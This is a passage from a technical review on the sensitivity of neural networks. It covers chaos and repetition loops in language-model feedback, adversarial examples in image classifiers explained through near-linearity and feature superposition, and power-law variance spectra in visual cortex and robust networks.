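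Some recent methods feed the model the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies a simple version in which a fixed prompt is followed by one such average. At each step, the model's new average replaces the previous one, so the context stays the same length.

One step multiplies a very small difference by

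(1/T) × C × J.

J is the Jacobian of the network up to its final hidden state. T is the temperature, which divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities. C is the covariance of the token vectors under those probabilities, so it is large when tokens with very different vectors compete. (This form applies to models that use the same vectors to read and to predict tokens.)

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and their vectors are a distance D apart, then C/T is D² × p(1 − p)/T along the line between the vectors. The table gives p(1 − p)/T for the two logit gaps used earlier.

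| Temperature | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0000000000009 |

At low temperature, near ties amplify differences and clear choices remove them, much as in greedy decoding. At high temperature, the loop shrinks differences whether the choice is close or clear. Jones proves that the loop shrinks every difference and settles on a single fixed point if T exceeds the largest norm of J times a quarter of the squared distance between the two most distant token vectors. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, that distance is 1.21 and the largest norm found was 154,000, so the guarantee requires a temperature of at least about 56,000. In four long series of runs without steering, chaos occurred only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. The guarantee is so loose because it is based on the worst case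 at every step.

Jones also steers the model by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream. In one map of Qwen2.5-0.5B over temperature and steering strength, about 30% of settings were chaotic. In a sample of 192 of these chaotic settings, 143 stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps. Without steering, 11 of 14 models still showed chaos at some temperature.

Most of the growth that steering adds in Qwen2.5-0.5B comes from the readout, the step from the final hidden state to the next average. Compared with nearly unsteered runs at the same temperature, chaotic runs had about 13 times as much stretching per step in the readout and about the same amount in the network. When Jones recombined the steered and unsteered parts along the same recorded states, the steered readout with the unsteered network raised the growth rate by 0.81 per step, while the unsteered readout with the steered network lowered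 it by 0.49. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the readout's effect was smaller and could have been zero. But Jones proves that without the network, the loop in Qwen2.5-0.5B could have neither cycles nor chaos.

Changing only how requests are grouped into batches can change the rounding errors. In 64-bit arithmetic, this eventually changed the most probable tokens in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. If an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows with an exponent of 0.3 per step, it reaches 1% after about 107 steps, while a bfloat16 error of 0.4% reaches 1% in about three. In bfloat16, even the periodic loops separated within a step or two in nearly every case.

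### Repetition loops

Models can also get stuck repeating a phrase, and two runs with different histories write the same tokens once they fall into the same loop. Jones gives an example with continuous feedback in which the most probable tokens repeat every eight steps as ". This is there is a is a". A small difference shrinks to about 1% of its size in each cycle, and a computer-assisted proof confirms that the loop attracts nearby states. At other settings, two loops are stable, and the starting state determines which one the model enters.

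In ordinary generation, sampling lets a model escape from a loop. Farid found in GPT-2 and Pythia that the chance of escaping at each token is roughly proportional to e^(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature and Δ is the logit gap between the repeated token and its best competitor. The gap widens as the phrase repeats and then levels off. With a gap of 5, a model escapes after about 150 tokens on average at a temperature of 1, but after about 22,000 at 0.5. The temperature needed to escape within N tokens on average is about Δ/ln N, which for the same gap is 1.09 for 100 tokens and 0.54 for 10,000.

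Raising the temperature prevents loops but eventually makes text incoherent. Farid found that only a narrow range of temperatures avoided both problems, and for some prompts no temperature did. Automatic methods that raised the temperature or deleted the repeated text removed the loops, but didn't produce more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

### Why a reworded prompt is not a small change

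Replacing a word with a synonym barely changes a prompt's meaning, but it replaces one token vector with another. Jaca and colleagues note that the vectors of distinct tokens are nearly at right angles. Two such vectors of equal length are about 1.41 times that length apart. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest distance between two token vectors is about 3,000 times the size of the random changes they made in a related model, so even a much smaller distance would be large by comparison. Adding a word also shifts the position of every later token.

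Sensitivity to wording is different from sensitivity to small input changes, because two wordings are far apart as inputs. A model that answers both alike has brought them together, as learned representations should under the smoothness view. A model may still respond smoothly around each wording even if it answers the two differently.

Jones compared 19 prompts in Qwen2.5-0.5B's continuous loop, where changing the prompt changes the map that the loop repeats. The prompts included versions of the original with the words in random order and with a happier or sadder tone. Under each prompt, between 5.9% and 14.9% of settings were chaotic, but the chaotic settings were largely different from prompt to prompt. Of the settings that were chaotic under the original prompt or a given alternative, only 1–37% were chaotic under both. Changing only where the loop began, by using a random starting vector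 with the original prompt, left about 99% of settings with the same label.

### Whether different wording means different answers

Different texts can lead to the same answer. In Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats, Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same code across formats for only 26% of programming problems, but the pass-or-fail result was the same for 98%. TinyLlama gave the same final answer to 58% of maths problems and the same text for 41%.

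Overall scores can also stay similar when individual answers change. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27% of 100 maths problems in one format and 28% in the other, but 19 problems changed between right and wrong. For Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66%, only 2% changed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 89% of such problems with greedy decoding, and Jones found that a different batch size changed only 2.3% of its answers. These comparisons suggest that answers are more stable when a model can solve the problems reliably, though the models and prompts also differed.

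Small differences can change results more when problems are harder and the reasoning is longer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites measurements by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. Yuan and colleagues found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or fewer than three of the 30 problems. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was only 1 point.

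In three reasoning models that Jones tested with ordinary sampling, changing the batch size changed 10–22% of answers. All 132 changes occurred on problems where at least one run hit its token limit, and the 477 answers from runs that finished all stayed the same. Finished reasoning may be much more stable, but the problems on which a model finishes are probably also easier. When the limit for one of the models was raised from 1,536 to 4,096 tokens, 17% of its answers still changed. None of these tests covers open-ended writing, where different texts have no single correct answer to converge on.

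### Whether ordinary generation is chaotic

Jaca and colleagues conclude that their model operates near the edge of chaos. Chaos requires small differences to grow exponentially on average, and many of Jones's continuous loops meet this condition over long runs. In ordinary generation, a small difference might instead stay about the same size until two possible next tokens are nearly tied.

The results for different number formats help distinguish these possibilities. FP32's rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller than bfloat16's. If differences grew with an exponent of 0.3 per token, FP32 errors would reach the size of bfloat16 errors after only 37 tokens, and long answers would still diverge. If differences stayed the same size, FP32 would make token changes about 65,000 times rarer, assuming very small gaps are no more common than slightly larger ones.

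Yuan and colleagues' measurements favour the near-tie explanation. In FP32, each AIME answer had the same length in all 12 configurations, although the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens. A difference that grows less than 65,000-fold over 10,000 tokens has a growth exponent below about 0.001 per token. On the 500 maths problems, a few of the reasoning models' answers changed length in FP32, as would happen with occasional near ties.

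The word "chaos" also describes ordinary generation poorly because the context keeps growing. Farid points out that the model never returns to an earlier state, so even in a repetition loop, only the most recent tokens repeat.

To test directly whether chaotic growth or near ties are responsible, one could run a model in 64-bit arithmetic and make the initial disturbance 1,000 times smaller. If the cause is chaotic growth with an exponent of 0.3, the first changed token would appear about 23 tokens later. If the cause is near ties, it would take about 1,000 times as long to appear.

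## Why chosen perturbations succeed where random ones fail

Many experiments on sensitivity use random changes, as Jaca and colleagues did with the vectors that encode a prompt. A network that hardly responds to random changes can still fail completely on a deliberately chosen one. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network misclassify it, although its true class stays the same. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported such inputs for deep networks in 2013. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks are nearly linear. They also introduced adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data.

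### How robust image classifiers are in 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack alters them to cause an error. In the main test on CIFAR-10, the attack may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
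|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best listed in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best listed network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66%. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 46.69% over 30 robust models, with changes of at most 4 steps.

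These figures are upper bounds, because a better attack might succeed where the standard ones fail. One network scored 75.28% against the standard set of attacks, but RobustBench lowered this to 73.10% after an attack adapted to the network's design. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 from their own tests, but the leaderboard did not list their model in April 2026. A mathematical proof gives a lower bound. For one small network on the leaderboard, a proof guarantees correct classification of 32.24% of images under any allowed change, and attacks leave 32.64% correct, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. That network classifies only 44.73% of unchanged images correctly.

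### Many tiny changes that add up

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output of a single linear unit. Suppose the unit has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Raising every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 increases the weighted sum by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum typically changes by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. This ratio of 100 is the factor of √d, described in the first section, between the steepest direction and a typical one. The probability that a random pattern matches all 10,000 signs is about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰.

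If each of the 10,000 inputs is 1 or −1 and unrelated to the weights, the sum is typically about 100 in size, so a change of 100 is enough to cancel it. That takes a 1% change in each input. With 100 inputs, the sum is typically about 10, and cancelling it takes a 10% change in each. A linear function with more inputs can therefore be overturned by a smaller change to each one.

However, a strong response isn't necessarily a mistake. If the correct answer is the sign of this sum, the chosen change alters the correct answer too. To explain adversarial examples, we also need to know why a network responds strongly in directions that don't affect the true class.

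### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proved that large random noise can fail to reveal a weakness that a tiny chosen change exposes. In the simplest case, where an input lies close to a flat boundary between two classes, the probability that a random change carries it across falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

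Suppose the boundary is 1 unit away and the random change is 5 units long. The change crosses the boundary only if at least a fifth of its length is directed straight toward the boundary. This happens about 2% of the time in 100 dimensions, about once in 10 billion tries in 1,000 dimensions, and less than once in 10²⁸ tries in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

Sutton and colleagues also tested trained networks. For each image that an attack could flip, they recorded the length of the smallest successful change they found. They then tried 2,000 random changes and counted the image as flipped if any succeeded. Each CIFAR-10 network separated two classes, and the figures for these networks are medians over pairs of classes.

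| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped by a chosen change | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Of these, flipped by random changes up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | not tested |
| Up to 5 times as long | 2.6% | not tested |
| Up to 10 times as long | 40.6% | 2.5% |

Random changes failed much more often, especially for the larger ImageNet photographs, but they succeeded more often than the flat-boundary calculation predicts. For CIFAR-10, the calculation predicts that random changes 10 times as long would flip about 0.003% of images, but they flipped 40.6%. The real boundaries may curve around the images, or there may be other boundaries in many directions. The attack may also have missed the shortest successful change.

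The chance that random noise succeeds depends on the margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change of length 5 typically moves an input by only 5/√3,072, or 0.09, along any given direction. It therefore easily crosses a boundary 0.09 away but almost never crosses one at a distance of 1. Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case in which the typical margin shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, and random noise keeps a fixed chance of success. Under random noise, a network with a modest margin can look more stable than one with almost none, even though a small chosen change causes errors in both.

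Random noise is a poor defence for the same reason. When Sutton and colleagues added it to CIFAR-10 images during training, even large amounts didn't significantly reduce the networks' susceptibility to attacks, and accuracy dropped sharply. The stable regions of language models may also have nearby boundaries in directions that nobody has tested.

### Adversarial examples in random ReLU networks

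Networks can have this weakness before any training. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved this in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) for networks with a fixed number of layers, independent Gaussian weights and one output whose sign gives the class. For any fixed input, a small step along the gradient very probably changes the sign. The ratio of the step's length to the input's length is at most a constant times 1/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. The single linear unit has the same dependence on d.

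The proof shows that a random network is nearly linear around each input. If the input has length √d, the output is probably no larger than some constant, and the gradient is no smaller than another constant. If the gradient stayed the same, following it for a constant distance would therefore bring the output to zero. When the dimension d is large, that distance is tiny compared with the input's length.

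A ReLU network's gradient changes abruptly whenever a unit switches on or off, so Bartlett and colleagues had to show that few units switch within this distance. If two inputs are a distance R apart, their difference in a later layer is at most about R/√w of that layer's total activity, where w is the width of the narrowest layer up to that point, ignoring constants and logarithms. If R is 1, this limit is 1% when w is 10,000 and 10% when w is 100. A wider layer later in the network doesn't lower it. When the difference is a smaller share of the activity, fewer units switch and the gradient changes less.

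Narrow layers also make the proof possible. Bartlett and colleagues need their bounds to hold at every point in a ball around the input, so they check a fine grid of points and extend the result to the points in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. After a narrow layer, the image of the ball has no more dimensions than that layer has units, so a much smaller grid is enough. They therefore cut the network at its narrow layers and analyse each segment separately.

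The theorem's proof requires the narrowest layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest, and the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. No network that anyone could build meets this condition, but earlier experiments by Bubeck and others found adversarial examples in random networks that don't meet it. The result fails for networks whose depth grows as a power of d, because these can compute nearly the same output for every input.

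Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay this close to linear. They also point out that the law of robustness, a theorem about the Lipschitz constants of networks that fit noisy data, can't explain why adversarial examples are so common, because it doesn't describe how a network behaves near typical inputs.

A nearly linear network is vulnerable only if its gradient is also large compared with its output. Bartlett and colleagues cite Qin and others, who trained networks to be both locally linear and robust. RobustBench lists the resulting network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 52.84%, compared with 0% for standard training.

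### Predictive but fragile features

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that chosen perturbations succeed because of the data. Images contain patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse, and training a network only for accuracy favors their use.

Suppose each of 10,000 inputs averages 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, with random variation of 0.1 around the average. A single input is almost useless for telling the classes apart, because its variation is ten times its average. The sum of all the inputs averages 100 or −100 and varies by only about 10, so its sign almost always indicates the right class. But shifting every input by 0.02 towards the other class moves the sum by 200 and makes the answer almost always wrong, although 0.02 is a fifth of each input's ordinary variation. If people judge the class by something else, such as the shape of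 an animal, they won't notice the difference.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Ilyas's group changed images so that a network misclassified them, labelled each image with the wrong class the network had assigned, and trained a new network on these images. For example, they might change a photograph of a dog to make the first network classify it as a cat, then label it "cat". The new network still classified ordinary images correctly, so the changes must have contained something that also helps to identify cats in ordinary photographs.

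Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain this result. On their account, the changes activate combinations of useful features that overlap inside the original network, and the new network learns from those combinations. The experiment shows that the changes carry usable information about the classes, but not whether that information was fragile in the images themselves or became fragile because of how the original network stored it.

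### How interference adds up in superposition

Reading one feature in superposition also picks up parts of the others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and unit direction vᵢ, the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

Interference is the sum of the contributions from active features. It usually stays small because ordinary inputs activate only a few features. An attacker can activate many features slightly, with signs that make all their contributions add up.

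If 100 features are spread evenly through 20 dimensions, the overlaps vᵢ · vⱼ have a typical size of about 0.2. An ordinary input that contains one other feature at strength 1 then adds about 0.2 to the reading of feature j, which a threshold of 0.3 filters out. A chosen perturbation can instead change all 99 other features by 0.05 each, with the sign of each change matching the sign of that feature's overlap with feature j. Each change adds only about 0.01 to the reading, but together they add about 0.99, nearly as much as if feature j were present at strength 1. With random signs, the total would typically be about 0.1, which is below the threshold.

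The change has a total length of 0.05 × √99, or about 0.5. Changing feature j itself by that amount would raise its reading by only 0.5, so the attack is about twice as effective even though it leaves feature j unchanged. If every feature had its own dimension, changing the others would have no effect on feature j's reading.

### Varying superposition in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis used the same numbers, 100 features and 20 hidden units, in networks that had to reconstruct their input. They controlled superposition by varying density, the probability that a feature is present, from 100% down to 10% across thirty networks. When features are rarely present together, interference rarely causes errors, so the network stores more of them. The attack perturbations were 10% as long as the average input vector.

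Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension. The correlation was about 0.99 for attacks calculated directly from the overlaps. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs the networks are tested on, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of superposition. But adversarial training at a fixed sparsity reduced the number of features per dimension, which suggests that the link between vulnerability and superposition isn't due only to the change in inputs.

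The amount of superposition doesn't fully determine vulnerability. Vulnerability to gradient-based attacks dipped when the networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Each feature then interferes mainly with its opposite, so an attacker has few sources of interference to combine. Many adversarially trained networks were also more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension.

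*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose correct answer can be recalculated after every change to the input. Each input contains separate evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input through a bottleneck and then scores each class. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

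When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. At a fixed bottleneck width, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. These results are good evidence that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples.

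Stevinson and colleagues also calculated the best attack from the overlaps and compared it with attacks that a standard gradient method found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence, because in a linear network the gradient points in the calculated direction anyway.

They don't claim that superposition is necessary, and it can't be. The classifier that sums 10,000 weak clues has a single output and nothing for it to overlap with, yet a shift of 0.02 in each input makes it misclassify.

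### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows how to vary superposition in an ordinary image classifier without changing anything else. Gorton and Lewis instead compared versions of ResNet18 that had received different amounts of adversarial training. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better.

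Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But adversarial training might also make a network discard fine detail. Its activations would then be simpler and easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap.

In the last group of layers, an attack with many gradient steps also raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 on ordinary images to 351. A single-step attack raised it only to 128, so activating many extra features may be typical of strong attacks and not of adversarial examples in general.

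Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with bottlenecks of different sizes just before the final class scores. They then measured how each attack affected the classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well with 2 bottleneck dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly with 10 (0.16). On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

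Part of this pattern is unavoidable because, with a two-dimensional bottleneck, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so an attack that changes one score has to change most of the others in a related way. The correlations show that attacks on image classifiers exploit the overlaps, but not how much of the vulnerability the overlaps cause. The narrowest bottleneck also reduced accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images from 89.3% to 58.7%.

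Similar side effects appeared without a bottleneck. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the representations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Superposition can therefore increase even in a layer with many unused dimensions.

In this account, narrow layers make a trained network vulnerable by forcing features to share dimensions. Their role is nearly the opposite in the theorem about random networks, which requires even the narrowest layers to be wide enough for the function to stay nearly linear.

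### What each explanation predicts about transfer

A small change computed to fool one network often also fools networks trained separately. This is called transfer, and any full explanation of why chosen perturbations succeed has to account for it.

Near-linearity alone doesn't explain why attacks transfer between networks. The gradients of two independent random networks with 10,000 inputs typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, so an attack computed on one would affect the other about as much as random noise does. For attacks to transfer, training must align the gradients, which near-linearity doesn't imply.

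If fragile features are the cause, attacks should transfer between networks that learned the same patterns from the data, even if the networks store them differently. If superposition is the cause, attacks should transfer only if the networks also arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues tested the effect of arrangement with 7 classes in 2 dimensions. When the evidence for different classes was independent, each training run arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, every run produced nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. When the classes were paired, 33% transferred.

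Transfer between ordinary classifiers can't distinguish between these two explanations, because networks trained on the same photographs learn similar patterns and also arrange their classes similarly. Stevinson and colleagues found this when they repeated their vision experiments from different random starts.

A better test would train networks on the same data but fix their class directions beforehand, using the same directions for some networks and unrelated ones for others. If attacks transferred equally well in both groups, the shared patterns in the data would be the main cause, but superposition would be the better explanation if they transferred only between networks with the same directions. The earlier layers might still arrange their features alike in all the networks, so the result would apply most directly to the final layer.

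Synthetic data would allow a more complete comparison, because an experimenter could control separately whether the data contain many weak clues and whether the network has a dimension for every feature. If fragile features cause the vulnerability, it should depend on the clues even in the wider network, and if superposition causes it, it should depend on the width even when the data lack those clues. Repeating the experiment with more input dimensions, but the same features and network width, would show how much high input dimension adds to either effect.

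## What the variance spectrum says about how smooth a code must be

An attack measures a network's sensitivity around one input at a time. Another approach estimates smoothness from how the representations of thousands of inputs are spread through state space. Neuroscientists developed it for the visual cortex, where they can record responses to images but can't compute a Jacobian. They call the map from inputs to patterns of activity a "code".

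### Principal components and fine detail

The representations of many inputs form a cloud of points. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. The variance spectrum lists the variances along these directions from largest to smallest. If the spectrum is flat, the points spread equally in every direction and inputs are easy to tell apart. If it falls steeply, most of the variation is along a few directions, and many neurons carry the same information.

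In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) use a simple model in which the input is an angle θ, such as the orientation of a line. The nth pair of units responds with n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ, so its variance is proportional to n^(−α). A larger exponent α means a faster fall. Units with a higher n oscillate faster as the angle changes, so they carry finer detail. Differentiating and adding up the squares gives the squared slope of the whole code:

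S = Σ n² × n^(−α) = Σ n^(2−α).

With 1,000 pairs and α = 4, S is 1.64, and the finest 500 pairs contribute only 0.06% of it. With α = 2, every pair contributes 1, so S is 1,000 and grows without limit as more pairs are added. The finest 500 pairs then contribute half of S but hold only 0.06% of the variance, so fine detail accounts for much of the response to small changes while barely affecting the overall arrangement of the points.

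### The theorem and its thresholds

In this model, S stays finite only if α is above 3. More generally, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) proved in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that when inputs vary in d dimensions, a smooth code needs component variances that fall faster than n^−(1 + 2/d).

This threshold comes from the same sum. In d dimensions, the number of wave patterns with frequencies up to k grows as k^d, so the nth component has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The squared slope is then Σ n^(2/d − α), which is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d.

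| Input dimensions d | Exponent that a smooth code must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.25 |
| Very many | just above 1 |

Stringer and colleagues argued that a code should be as close to flat as smoothness allows, which would put its exponent near the threshold.

By the theorem, a spectrum that falls slowly rules out a smooth code, but a fast fall doesn't guarantee one. For example, a single neuron whose response jumps from 0 to 1 at some angle isn't smooth, but it has only one nonzero variance, so its spectrum falls as fast as possible.

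A code that fails the condition can still give nearby inputs nearby representations. With α = 2 and unlimited pairs, the code is about 2.2 across. Angles 0.01 radians apart have representations 0.18 apart, and angles 0.0001 radians apart have representations 0.018 apart. Making the input difference 100 times smaller therefore makes the distance between representations only 10 times smaller, whereas with α = 4 that distance would also become 100 times smaller. Researchers call the rough code fractal, referring to the steepness of the map from inputs to representations, but in the belief-state fractals of small transformers the word describes the set of reachable states.

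### The measurements in mice

Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake mice. The mice saw nearly 3,000 natural images twice each, and the researchers counted only variation that recurred at the second showing. The variance of the nth principal component was roughly proportional to 1/n.

The mouse spectrum kept its shape when the researchers whitened the images to remove the correlations between pixels. This suggests that the cortex did not inherit its power-law spectrum from natural images, which have one too. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* reports that networks with random weights do inherit the exponent of their inputs. In the mouse, images that varied in fewer dimensions gave larger exponents, as the theorem predicts.

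The results for lower-dimensional images are the better evidence for smoothness. Natural images vary in so many dimensions that their threshold is close to 1, and in an unlimited population the variances must fall faster than 1/n anyway for their total to be finite. An exponent near 1 for natural images therefore adds little evidence that the code is smooth. A one-dimensional set has a much stricter requirement, an exponent above 3.

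### Macaques and robust image classifiers

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, applied the same method to recordings from macaque V1 and again found an exponent near 1. But they had data from only 166 neurons and caution that the exponent might change with more.

They also measured the exponent in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and ResNet18, using components 10 to 999 of the responses to about 2,800 photographs. Adversarially trained versions had higher exponents than ordinary versions at every layer, but still well below 1. The adversarially trained versions also predicted the macaque responses better. Many units in all the networks preferred very fine stripes, a preference few macaque neurons share. Adversarial training brought the preferences somewhat closer to the macaque's, raising a similarity score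 from 0.763 to 0.817 in ResNet50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 in ResNet18. The standard deviations were 0.03 to 0.04, so the ResNet18 difference is small compared with the uncertainty.

Kong and colleagues regard these results as consistent with the theorem, but the theorem can't explain the classifiers' weakness by itself. A convolutional ReLU network with fixed weights has a finite Lipschitz constant, so an exponent below 1 over a thousand components doesn't mean its slope is infinite. The spectrum also describes variation among photographs, while an adversarial example can differ from the original image in ways that photographs rarely differ from each other. The match with cortex isn't general either, since *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* found that networks whose variance was spread over more dimensions predicted most visual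 regions better, with monkey V1 as an exception.

### A broken power law

Pospisil and Pillow (2024) argue in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that the original method makes the spectrum look too flat because noise tilts the directions it identifies as principal components. Suppose the true variances along two directions are 4 and 1, and noise tilts both directions by 30 degrees. The measured variances are then 3.25 and 1.75, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9. When Pospisil and Pillow simulated recordings with a known exponent, the original method consistently underestimated it.

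Their own method estimates the averages of the variances, of their squares and of higher powers without first identifying any directions, then finds the spectrum that best reproduces these averages. In all seven mouse recordings, a spectrum with two exponents fitted better than a single power law. The exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. The peer-reviewed version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), also reports a broken power law.

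The new spectrum needs 357 components to capture 75% of the variance and a 1/n spectrum needs 902, but the two spectra are more alike than this gap makes them look. The first 357 components of a 1/n spectrum with 10,000 components capture about 66% of the variance, and the first ten capture about 30%, the same share that Pospisil and Pillow found. The change matters more for the theory, because an exponent of 1.2 is above the threshold for natural images. The mouse code could still be smooth, but it would no longer be at the limit of smoothness, and its apparent position at that limit was the main support for the proposed trade-off.

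Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise could explain the spectrum without any smoothness constraint. The most efficient linear code gives every component the same variance when inputs are nearly noiseless, but averages over the inputs when they are noisy, which makes the spectrum fall steeply. A weakness of their estimate of the later exponent, the slope of the small variances, is that it depends partly on assuming the spectrum consists of two power laws, because averages of high powers depend mostly on the largest variances.

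The variance spectra of artificial networks can also follow broken power laws. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* attributes the weak robustness of conventionally trained networks to the second part of the spectrum falling too slowly, which agrees with the original theory.

### Why a rough code may still be informative

Tatsukawa and Teramae question whether a rough code carries less information in the first place. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely an input can be estimated from noisy responses. Its inverse is the smallest error variance that an unbiased decoder can achieve. Their model has input noise, which disturbs the angle before any neuron responds, and neural noise, which disturbs each neuron independently. If σ_in and σ_n are the standard deviations of the two, the Fisher information is

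I = S / (σ_n² + σ_in² × S),

where S is the squared slope from before. A steeper code spreads different angles further apart, so neural noise hides less of the difference between them. But it amplifies input noise just as much as real differences in angle. As S grows without limit, the information therefore approaches 1/σ_in² and neural noise stops mattering.

The table gives results for an unlimited number of neurons when both standard deviations are 0.01. The activity cost is the sum of the squared noise-free responses.

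| Exponent α | Squared slope S | Smallest typical error, in radians | Activity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.0135 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 0.0127 | 1.08 |
| 3 | infinite | 0.0100 | 1.20 |
| 2 | infinite | 0.0100 | 1.64 |

When the exponent falls below the threshold of 3, the code is no longer smooth, but precision stays at its maximum while activity keeps rising. If activity is penalized even slightly, the best exponent is therefore exactly at the threshold. Tatsukawa and Teramae find the same for inputs with more dimensions, so they attribute the exponent that Stringer and colleagues observed to a need to limit energy use rather than a need for smoothness.

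The formula assumes that noise is small enough to treat the code as a straight line around each input. This assumption is hardest to justify for a code with infinite slope, so Tatsukawa and Teramae also built a decoder and measured its errors directly. As they added neurons, the decoder's precision approached the predicted value. Removing the neurons that carried the finest detail made little difference until few neurons were left, but removing those that carried coarse detail soon caused large errors.

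The broken power law is a problem for this explanation too. Tatsukawa and Teramae show that information still rises as the exponents fall when the spectrum has two parts. But their energy argument predicts an exponent at the threshold, which is about 1 for natural images, and 1.2 is above that. A larger energy penalty could raise the optimal exponent, but it would then depend on the size of the penalty, which nobody has measured.

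### The human brain imaging result

In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed functional MRI scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes. The variance spectrum followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of components, with an exponent of about 1.6 that was similar across people. Many of the components were also shared between people.

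The exponent of 1.6 doesn't show that the human code is smoother than the mouse code, because the two studies used different statistical methods. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* applied one method to both species and found a power law in each. But each point in the human scans combines the activity of about 100,000 neurons, so rough responses of single neurons could average out. Gauthaman and colleagues found a similar slope in a frontal region that responded much more weakly to the images, which suggests that the slope doesn't depend on processing specific to vision.

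### Which decoder can read a rough code

The smoothness explanation assumes that the fine detail in a rough code will impair any decoder that reads it. Tatsukawa and Teramae instead consider the best possible decoder, and a real brain area may not decode that well. They also measure average error under random noise, which can be small even when a deliberately chosen perturbation would cause a large error.

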